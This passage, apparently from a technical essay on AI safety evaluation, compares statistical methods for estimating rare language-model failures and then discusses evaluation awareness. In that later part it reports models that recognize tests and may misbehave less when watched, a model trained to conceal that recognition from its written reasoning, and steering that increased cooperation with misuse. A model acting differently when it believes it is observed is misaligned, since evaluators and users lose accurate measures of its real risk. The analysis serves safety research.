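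Researchers have estimated rare failures by extrapolation and by importance sampling. Extrapolation extends a trend from the most dangerous test queries, and importance sampling draws responses from an altered model that fails more often. A third approach, splitting, copies runs that seem to be heading toward a failure. Each method relies on a statistical assumption in place of the mechanics an engineer would use.

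### A line through the ten worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how dangerous the worst query will be when a model receives far more queries than anyone tested. They start from the per-query failure probability $p$. Because these probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, they convert each one to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

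A failure probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. Any forecast score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values in big samples tend toward one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which engineers also use for yearly maximum loads. Far out in its tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ follows a straight line, $a\psi + b$, with a negative slope $a$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds:

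$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Suppose an evaluator has tested 1,000 queries. The fitted line puts one query in 100 above a failure probability of 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 above 1 in 10,000. That makes $a = -5.68$ and $b = -19.5$, and the line gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | Score that one query exceeds | Failure probability of that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
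| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 2.2 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

If the line holds for even rarer queries, the average failure rate over all queries is about 1.3 in a million. Roughly 90% of that rate comes from the most dangerous 0.1% of queries, and the evaluator would expect to have tested only one of those. Most of the estimate therefore comes from the extended part of the line, just as the spring structure's failure probability came mostly from loads that nobody had recorded.

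The forecast is also very sensitive to small changes in the fit. If the line had put the top query in 1,000 at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 3.4 in 10,000, about 50 times lower.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues then calculated the probability that each query would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the tested model and no sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two versions of Claude from 2024 and the corresponding base models.

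When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the settings. They compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
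|---|---|---|
| Error for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts for the worst query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error for the share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error for the chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline does worse because its shape depends on all the test queries, and most of them provide little information about the most dangerous ones. But the line's forecasts are also sometimes far off. An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

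One fixed sentence is also a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5, but the failures in this test were much more common, which makes forecasting easier. When every test query failed less than half the time but a later query failed more than half the time, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases.

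This version works without access to token probabilities, but sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 test queries takes 100,000 runs, far more than the few thousand that many evaluators can run.

The method also did well on less adversarial inputs. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before users arrive, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Estimates of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points with the line and 12 with the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a multiple-choice answer may not predict what a model does when it can act.

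In all these experiments, the test queries and the later queries came from the same distribution because the team split one large collection in two. An evaluator forecasting a product's failures has to assume that future users' queries will also come from the test distribution. That assumption can fail because attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it. If one query in 10,000 is of a kind absent from the test distribution, the top ten scores provide no information about that kind of query.

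### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling estimates the failure probability of a single prompt. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels $y$ a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the sum of $p(y)h(y)$ over all possible responses. Now take an altered model that gives response $y$ with probability $q(y)$, and multiply and divide by $q(y)$:

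$$P = \sum_y p(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the altered model. With $k$ such responses, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Each failure has weight $p(y)/q(y)$ instead of 1. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

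Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 runs, always with the same response, and the altered model gives that response half the time. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0002. In 500 runs of the altered model, about 250 fail, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative error is 4.5%. Counting the original model's failures would take five million runs to reach the same accuracy.

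Angell and colleagues make the altered model by changing the original's internal activations so that harmful responses become more common. They keep it close to the original by blending in the original model's token probabilities or by returning to the original partway through a response. Either method limits how widely the importance weights vary. They choose the strength of the alteration in a trial on 10% of the requests, then use the same altered model for every request.

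The tests covered 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models, most of which had between one and eight billion parameters. The method's estimates agreed with those from counting but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. This reduction is large but far smaller than the factor of 10,000 in the example, because real failures take many forms.

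The counts used for comparison came from 10,000 responses to each request. At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of failures is one, so the count is very uncertain. The comparison also left out every request with a count of zero. At 1 in 10,000, this would exclude 37% of requests, and the counts for the rest would be too high on average. The evidence is therefore good for probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and above, weaker near 1 in 10,000, and absent for the much smaller estimates the method can also produce.

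Importance sampling also does not correct the judge's errors, so false alarms inflate the estimate just as they do in plain counting.

### When a few responses carry the estimate

The weights cause trouble when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. The example could instead have an original model with two kinds of failure, A and B, each with a probability of 5 in 100,000, and an altered model that produces A in half its runs but B in only 1 in 10,000.

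In 500 runs, there is a 95% chance that B never appears. The estimate is then about 5 in 100,000, half the true value, and its calculated error is still under 5%, so the evaluator has no warning that it is too low. If B appears once, its weight of 0.5 raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. The estimates average to the true value over many repetitions, but almost none of them is close to it. An AK-MCS surrogate that has missed a failure region also produces an estimate that is too low, with a small calculated error.

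Long responses make this worse because the weight is a product over tokens. For a 300-token response, the weight is 0.002 if the original model's probability for each token is 2% lower than the altered model's, and 380 if it is 2% higher.

Reichherzer and colleagues reported a case in which one response accounted for 99.1% of an estimate. When they altered the model somewhat more strongly and sampled again, that response didn't appear, and the new estimate was 283 times too low, even though the altered model was still producing failures. Across all 35 test cases, however, the median error was only a factor of 1.33.

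### Forecasting from importance sampling

Importance sampling also removes an obstacle to forecasting, since it can supply the per-query failure probabilities for which Jones and colleagues mostly substituted a fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues tried a simple forecast of this kind. If a share $s$ of the test queries have a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries does is

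$$1 - (1-s)^n$$

If $s$ is 1%, the chance is 63% for 100 new queries. If no test query exceeds the threshold, this formula gives a chance of zero for any $n$, whereas the fitted line can forecast results worse than the worst test query.

The forecasts matched the results on queries held back for testing, but those queries were probably closely related to the ones used for fitting. Both sets came from 7,725 queries, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. Angell and colleagues describe a random split, with 30% for fitting and 70% for testing, and do not mention keeping the rewordings of a request together. If they split the rewordings individually, each request had a 99.99% chance of appearing in both sets, with an average of seven or eight rewordings in the fitting set and the rest in the test set.

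The result therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is useful because wording matters a lot, as the previous section showed. But the result provides little evidence about requests on new subjects. To test the method on those, the team would have to put all 25 versions of a request on the same side of the data split.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

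Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) combines an altered model with extrapolation. Reichherzer and colleagues designed it for developers who have fine-tuned a model to make a failure rarer and want to know how rare it has become. They have both versions of the model, so they can calculate what the fine-tuning changed and apply that change in reverse.

Let $\lambda$ measure how far they go. At −1 the model is the fine-tuned version, at 0 it is the original, and above 0 it moves further away from the fine-tuning, so the failure becomes more common. The method then works as follows:

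1. Amplify: construct models at a range of values of $\lambda$.
2. Locate: draw 128 responses at each value, without labeling them, and measure how far their distribution has moved from the original model's. Use this to choose a value $\lambda^*$ at which failures are common but the failure rate has not begun to level off.
3. Estimate: draw 1,024 new responses at $\lambda^*$, label them, and extrapolate back to the original and fine-tuned models.

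The extrapolation needs the failure rate at $\lambda^*$ and the slope of its logarithm. A single batch gives both. The failure rate $P(\lambda)$ is the sum of the probabilities $p_\lambda(y)$ of all failing responses, so

$$\frac{d \ln P}{d\lambda} = \sum_{\text{failing } y} \frac{p_\lambda(y)}{P(\lambda)}\,\frac{d \ln p_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda}$$

The fraction is the probability of response $y$ among failures, which makes the right-hand side an average over failures. The developers can calculate the derivative for each sampled failure from its token probabilities, and the mean of these is the slope $s$. The estimate at any other value of $\lambda$ is

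$$\hat P(\lambda) = P(\lambda^*)\,e^{(\lambda - \lambda^*)s}$$

For the model that compares secret tokens, the procedure chose $\lambda^* = 4.5$, where 124 of 1,024 responses (12%) failed. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away. If the slope were 1.5 (an invented figure), its failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000. A slope 10% higher would divide that estimate by 2.3, and errors in the slope matter more the further developers extrapolate. The method also assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate stays on a straight line over the whole distance. No theory guarantees this, and Reichherzer and colleagues say their first success with such a line was partly luck.

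ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 failure rates of Qwen3-8B and its fine-tuned versions. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. On short expressions, each batch of 1,024 labeled responses came with about 2,600 unlabeled ones, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of labeled runs.

The same 1,024 responses can also give an importance sampling estimate. The table compares the two estimates on tasks that required the model to write a whole function. Coverage is the share of the target model's failures whose exact code also appeared among the amplified model's failures. A ratio of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count.

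| Direct count | Coverage | ALE extrapolation, ratio | Importance sampling, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 in 10,000 | 97% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 72 in 10,000 | 100% | 1.2 | 0.94 |

Importance sampling is more accurate when coverage is high but can be very wrong when it is low. Low coverage affects extrapolation less because extrapolation needs only the slope, which evaluators can also estimate from failures of another form. Evaluators can't calculate coverage without the direct count they are trying to avoid, but they can compare the two estimates and treat a large gap as a reason for caution.

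In the second and third rows, all the directly counted failures came from functions that loaded files safely but did not catch one kind of error. The benchmark recorded these as security failures, though they did not show the vulnerability it was testing for. The amplified model mostly did produce that vulnerability. So a mismatch between the directly counted failures and the amplified model's failures can come from how the judge defines failure, as well as from the model.

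The 41 comparisons also leave out the hardest cases, since each direct count had to include at least five failures. A stricter version of the rule for choosing $\lambda^*$ gave no estimate in 7 of 23 cases. The estimates are sensitive to this choice, and moving one unit beyond $\lambda^*$ left only 6 of 35 within a factor of three. All the tests used one small model and short pieces of code, with a fixed prompt for each estimate. ALE would not work for a failure that the fine-tuning had left unchanged.

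### Copying partial responses

Subset simulation estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones, by repeatedly copying the samples that come closest to failure. A language model writes its response one token at a time, so an evaluator can similarly copy the unfinished responses that seem closest to failure.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation. The method starts many responses at once, each with an equal share of the total weight, and pauses them at regular intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies some and drops others so that every group has about the same number, and divides each group's weight equally among its members. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the responses that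 end in failure.

Suppose 1,000 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look suspicious. The suspicious group has a total weight of 0.01 and the other group 0.99. After the copying and dropping, each group has 500 responses, each with a weight of 0.00002 in the suspicious group and 0.00198 in the other. If five suspicious responses end in failure, they contribute 0.0001 to the estimate. If one harmless-looking response also fails, it adds 0.00198, making the estimate about 21 times as large.

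The estimate is correct on average no matter how the evaluator forms the groups, because every token comes from the original model. Poorly chosen groups only make it noisier. Subset simulation drops every sample below its threshold, whereas this method always keeps some from the unpromising group. A failure that looks harmless at first can therefore still appear, but with a very large weight.

Liu and colleagues first tried the method on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, estimating how often it continued one opening with a toxic story. They counted 13 failures in about a million responses, which gives an estimated rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each trial of the new methods used 14,336 responses, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation over 40 trials, in units of 1 in 100,000. The figures for plain counting come from the formula in the first section.

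| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counting (expected) | 1.24 | 2.9 |
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping in the main comparison | 1.29 | 2.0 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score alone | 1.86 | 4.8 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 |
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 |

The best version grouped responses first by the model's internal activations and later by their toxicity score. Liu and colleagues report that its estimate was within 4% of the reference, but that is the error of the average over all 40 trials, or more than 570,000 responses. An evaluator would normally run only one trial, and the standard deviation of a single trial's estimate was 1.6 times the true rate. The method was about twice as efficient as plain counting, but with poor groups it was less efficient than counting. Importance sampling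 was also less efficient than counting on this prompt, although a few extreme weights can strongly affect its standard deviation over 40 trials.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the team used 1,024 responses per trial to estimate the rates of more common failures. For a rate of 2.5 in 1,000, the weighted ensemble's standard deviation was less than half what plain counting would give. For rates of about 26 and 38 in 1,000, it was no lower than plain counting's. These comparisons are rough because each category had only five trials, but splitting tends to help more as failures become rarer.

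Evaluators can reuse the responses if they later broaden their definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story, the true rate rose to 2.9 in 10,000. Without any new responses, the weighted ensemble versions that used internal activations came within about 2% of that rate on average. Importance sampling gave 1.2 in 10,000 because its altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

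### A limit state inside a small model

Multilevel splitting is even closer to subset simulation. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the failure is that a model's most likely next token is one particular token, and the randomness comes from the input text. A language model calculates a score for every token and the highest score wins, so there is a natural margin:

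$$g = \text{highest score of any other token} - \text{score of the target token}$$

The model outputs the target token when the margin $g$ falls below zero, just as a structure fails when its limit state function falls below zero. The method starts with random activations from the model's last layer and keeps those with the smallest margins. It copies these, moves the copies with short Markov chains, and repeats the process until the margin reaches zero. If each stage keeps one in ten activations, estimating a probability of 1 in 100 million takes eight stages.

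The chains move through activations instead of text because activations change smoothly, while replacing a single word can have a large effect. This approach needs a formula for how activations are distributed, which the method fits to activations from real inputs. Its main assumption is that the formula is accurate. Some of the largest underestimates occurred because rare activations were more common than the formula implied. The sampler can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

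These are the rarest events in this group of studies for which estimates have been checked against direct counts. The target probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and the reference counts came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. At 1 in a billion, that many inputs produce only about four hits, so the reference has an error of nearly 50%. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were sequences of independently chosen tokens. A harmful response to a real request has no such simple margin, since it depends on many tokens and on a judge's opinion of the whole response.

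### The cost of guessing too low

A developer who estimates a failure rate at a tenth of its true value may release a dangerous product, while one who overestimates it tenfold may delay a safe one. These mistakes have different costs, so the best estimation method depends on how much each matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a scoring rule that makes the choice explicit. If the true probability is $q$ and the estimate is $\hat q$, the penalty is

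$$q^{\alpha-2}\int_q^{\hat q} \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two mistakes. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, which many methods return for the rarest events. The factor in front makes a tenfold error cost nearly the same whether the true rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The rule is "proper", meaning that an evaluator who wants the lowest expected penalty should report an honest best estimate. With $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the penalties for a tenfold error are:

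| Exponent | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Squared error, the most familiar loss function, is a bad fit for rare failures. It penalizes a tenfold overestimate 100 times more than a tenfold underestimate, and it assigns a loss of only 0.5 to an estimate of zero.

The choice of the exponent $\alpha$ changed which method performed best. With equal penalties, multilevel splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When $\alpha$ was 2, a rival method that tended to overestimate did better. Evaluators should therefore decide how serious each mistake would be before they compare methods, or they may choose the penalty that favors the method they already use.

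Two of ALE's estimates in the table of function-writing tasks missed by a wide margin. One was about eight times too low and the other five times too high. If the rule penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally, the penalty for the low estimate is 1.8 times the penalty for the high one. With $\alpha$ at 2, the ratio is more than six.

### Access, rates and model sizes

The methods differ in what an evaluator must be able to see and in how far anyone has tested them.

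| Method | Main assumption | Access needed | Rarest case checked by brute force | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation, Jones and colleagues | The scores of the worst queries follow a line, and future queries resemble the test queries | Token probabilities, or many sampled responses per query | The worst of 90,000 queries | Claude models from 2024 |
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | The altered model fails in the same ways as the original | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 | Mostly 1 to 8 billion parameters |
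| ALE, Reichherzer and colleagues | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a line | Token probabilities of two versions | A few in 100,000 | 8 billion parameters |
| Weighted ensemble, Liu and colleagues | Unfinished responses give early signs of failure | Ability to pause and copy responses, and internal activations for the best results | 1.2 in 100,000 on the small model, 2.5 in 1,000 on the large one | 33 million and 8 billion parameters |
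| Multilevel splitting | A formula describes the model's activations | Internal activations | About 1 in a billion | One to four layers |

A bad assumption only makes a weighted ensemble's estimate noisier, but it can make the other methods' estimates wrong without making them look uncertain.

Extrapolation and multilevel splitting both cover untested inputs, although the splitting experiments used only random sequences of tokens. Importance sampling, ALE and weighted ensembles estimate the failure probability of a single prompt, so an evaluator who wants a product's failure rate has to repeat the estimate for many prompts and average the results. At 500 responses per prompt, 1,000 prompts require 500,000 responses.

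An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read the answers can use only plain counting and the expensive version of extrapolation, which samples many responses to every query. Developers have full access to their own models and could use all five methods.

The rarest events that researchers have checked are in the smallest models, largely because a reliable check requires counting how often the event occurs. Running a model millions of times is practical when each run is a short response from a small model, but not when each is a long agent task. None of these experiments involved an agent that works through a task with tools.

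## Where the physical assumptions fail for learned systems

The engineer's method also has a weakness, because the forward model is never exactly right. Even after updating, the Jindo Bridge model missed one measured frequency by 31%. Statisticians call this kind of error model discrepancy, the systematic difference between reality and the model at its best parameter values. Evaluators of AI systems have a similar problem, since a system may fail more often in use than in tests.

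### Calibrating a model that is wrong

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave the discrepancy a term of its own. Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, sets out their equation, which in slightly different symbols is

$$z_i = \rho\,\eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a measurement under conditions $x_i$, such as a known load, and $\eta$ is the model's prediction. The constant $\rho$ rescales the prediction, and many later studies set it to one. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise $\varepsilon_i$ but not the discrepancy $\delta(x)$, which is the same whenever the conditions are the same. Kennedy and O'Hagan treated the discrepancy as an unknown function and gave it a Gaussian process prior.

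O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, shows what happens to an analyst who leaves $\delta$ out, with an example from a 2014 study by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan. A machine turns effort $x$ into work. In the model, the work is $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency. In reality, friction takes a growing share, and the work is $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. The true efficiency, which the machine reaches only at very low effort, is 0.65. These are the estimates from measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4:

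| Measurements | Estimated efficiency | Distance from 0.65, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 6.6 |

More data made the analyst surer of a wrong value. With unlimited data, the estimate would settle at 0.565 with no uncertainty at all.

Knowing the true efficiency would not fix the model's predictions either. At an effort of 6, the machine does 3.0 units of work. The model predicts 3.4 with the fitted efficiency and 3.9 with the true one, because the fitted value partly compensates for the friction that the model leaves out.

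O'Hagan's other example is closer to predicting a failure from safe tests. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. An analyst who fits a slightly wrong model to 91 readings, all taken well before the peak, predicts a maximum temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6, but the true maximum is 12.2.

Adding a Gaussian process for $\delta$ helps with some of this. The estimate of the machine's efficiency becomes much less certain and no longer gets worse with more data, though it still misses 0.65. Predictions inside the tested range improve as data accumulate, but predictions at an effort of 6 do not. These problems remain because, for any efficiency, some function $\delta$ makes the equation fit perfectly. The data determine only the sum of the efficiency term and $\delta$, so the split between them depends on the prior.

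Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan therefore used what they knew about friction to set a prior in which $\delta$ is zero at zero effort and increasingly negative as effort rises. Better prior knowledge of $\delta$ improves the chance of recovering the true parameter, and extrapolation also requires that knowledge to be good outside the tested range. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) still describes parameters and discrepancy as inseparable without assumptions about the model's error, and warns that the prior for $\delta$ can influence the answer however much data the analyst collects.

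Few structural studies include a discrepancy term. Moravej, Chan and colleagues (2019) included one in *Vibration-based Bayesian model updating of civil engineering structures applying Gaussian process metamodel*, where they calibrated a model of a laboratory concrete box girder before and after cracking the girder. They fitted one Gaussian process to the finite element model and another to the discrepancy, and used several responses together because this helps to separate the two. The estimated stiffness of the concrete fell significantly after the damage, consistent with the visible cracks. Moravej and colleagues also take the small discrepancy as a sign that they estimated the girder's properties accurately. This is weak evidence by O'Hagan's argument, since a wrong stiffness can also leave a small discrepancy. The cracks are better evidence because they do not depend on the fit.

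The kernel for $\delta$ matters too. Kosikova, Sedehi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structural Identification using Gaussian Process Discrepancy Models*, found that most kernels fit the training data closely but can predict very badly outside it. They score each kernel partly on a held-back stretch of the record. *Model Discrepancy*, a set of university lecture slides, suggests a more physical remedy: deciding which parts of a model to trust, such as conservation laws, and putting the uncertainty into the other parts. An engineer can then extrapolate more safely, because the trusted laws still hold at higher loads.

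An evaluator can write a similar equation for the failure probability of a request $x$:

$$p_{\text{use}}(x) = p_{\text{test}}(x) + \delta(x)$$

The engineer measures the actual bridge, which reveals the discrepancy at least under test conditions. But the evaluator can learn nothing about $\delta$ from test results alone, even for requests that appear in both the test and real use.

### No equation from safe runs to failures

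The spring structure's small failure probability relied on an equation that holds at 105 kilonewtons as well as at 10. Engineers have equations they trust for most of a bridge, but not always for every part. Yan and colleagues say that joints and bonds are hard to describe physically, and that such difficulties have led some engineers to use purely statistical models. Those models have the same trouble extrapolating as the evaluator's.

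Scaling laws, the most successful regularities in machine learning, are empirical curves that relate a language model's average prediction error to its size, training data and training compute. Developers can use them to forecast how well a larger model will predict text. They are a poor substitute for mechanics here because they describe averages, and a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs barely changes an average. The line that Jones and colleagues fitted through the worst ten queries is closer to what an evaluator needs, but it extrapolates only across queries for one model.

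Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activations, could in principle let an evaluator measure an internal quantity in ordinary runs and work out what would push the model into failure, much as an engineer infers a beam's strength from its steel area. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether current methods can read one such state, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, but not to mention this in its written reasoning. The sign's presence or absence gave them a label for each response.

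They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model printed it. They used ten linear probes (simple classifiers that read activations), 22 readouts from a method that translates activations into likely words, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. None consistently beat chance. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case in several respects, since the model relied on conspicuous cues. But they built all the methods on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, which may have made the task harder.

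In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations and observe how its behavior changes. This gives evidence that an internal quantity affects behavior, but it does not yet give an equation for the failure rate at a given value of that quantity, let alone one tested on failures. In 2026, interpretability can help an evaluator explain a failure or look for more of them, but it cannot replace the limit state function.

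An evaluator may not need such a law, though. Laws are necessary for extrapolation, but an evaluator who samples requests from real use is interpolating, and can estimate the failure rate by counting failures, without a theory of why the system fails. This works as long as the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, users keep sending the same kinds of requests, and the system itself doesn't change.

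### Tests that the system recognizes

A test can change a bridge's behavior in ways an engineer can calculate. If 500 kilograms of equipment sit on the 10,000-kilogram spring structure during a vibration test, the frequency drops from 3.00 to 2.93 hertz, and the engineer adds the extra mass to the structural model. A language model, however, can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change how it behaves.

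Measurements of it disagree, depending on the method. The UK AI Security Institute tested two versions of Claude, the model family of the developer Anthropic. Donnelly and colleagues give these figures:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned the test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An evaluator would conclude that awareness had fallen by almost four-fifths from reading the transcripts alone, but that it had more than tripled from asking the model. Asking is also imperfect, because the question may prompt a recognition that was absent during the task.

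*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a probe could tell test prompts from real conversations better than chance. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, three times each, at most 6.1% of any model's answers showed signs of awareness, nearly all of them weak or ambiguous. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

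Recognition also varies widely between benchmarks. With no special instructions, Donnelly and colleagues' model printed its sign on 91% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, on none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and in 8% of real user conversations. The HarmBench figure is probably too low, because the original model had mentioned being evaluated in 14% of its responses to those requests.

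Developers now discuss models' awareness of being tested in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. For Mythos 5, Anthropic described the rates of awareness as significant and said the awareness was "not always verbalized". Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

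### How much recognition can hide

Suppose a model never fails when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. In real use it fails once in 1,000 runs. In 10,000 test runs, it recognizes 8,000 and passes them all. The other 2,000 contain about two failures, so the measured rate is about 2 in 10,000, one-fifth of the rate in real use.

In general, let $r$ be the share of tests the model recognizes, and let $c$ be its failure rate on recognized tests as a fraction of its rate on unrecognized ones. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, then

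$$R_{\text{use}} = \frac{R_{\text{test}}}{1 - r + rc}$$

The factor by which the evaluator has to multiply the measured rate is:

| Share of tests recognized | Never fails when it recognizes a test ($c=0$) | Fails half as often ($c=0.5$) | Fails 90% as often ($c=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| 100% | Cannot be calculated | 2.0 | 1.11 |

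In the bottom-left case, the model passes every test whatever its failure rate in use, so the posterior is the same as the prior however many tests are run. If the model recognizes 80% of tests, more runs help, but slowly. Only about 600 of 3,000 runs without a failure count as evidence, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

When the share of tests recognized is high, a small error in that share changes the correction a lot. If the true share is 90% instead of 80%, the factor in the first column is 10 instead of 5. The correction also depends on how recognition is measured. Under the same pessimistic assumption, the factor for Opus 4.6 is 1.02 if we count only the tests it mentioned unprompted, and 1.8 if we count those it identified when asked.

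The formula also assumes that recognition is unrelated to risk, which is doubtful because the most dangerous requests may look most like tests. In the earlier product, 1% of requests are risky and fail 5% of the time, while the rest fail once in 10,000. If the model recognizes every risky test and no others, which is only 1% of tests, the measured rate is about 1 in 10,000, while the true rate is 6 in 10,000.

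The size of $c$ therefore matters as much as the size of $r$, and researchers can estimate $c$ by steering a model away from the internal signs of test awareness and repeating the test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that steering modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior in that model, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal measurements found signs of awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios, and that steering against it increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic again found only modest effects on behavior but called them "trends worth watching".

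Results from studies outside Anthropic vary more. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study where adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another where similar edits had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a high $r$ does not imply a low $c$.

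These results make the worst column of the table unlikely for the models tested so far, at least for common kinds of misbehavior. They are less reassuring about rare failures, because a modest change in an average could hide a large change in something that happens once in 10,000 runs. Another limitation is that steering, according to Mowshowitz, reduced what Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested but had less effect on awareness that the model did not put into words. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates awareness and that reading a model's reasoning misses anything the model does not write down.

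Steering could also make the model look worse than it is. Anthropic suggests that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how Opus 4.6 spots misuse. If so, the same caution would protect real users, and steering would remove that safeguard. Comparing the failure rate in tests with the rate in monitored real use would help settle the question, since real use does not have to be made to look real.

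### Users who learn where the weak points are

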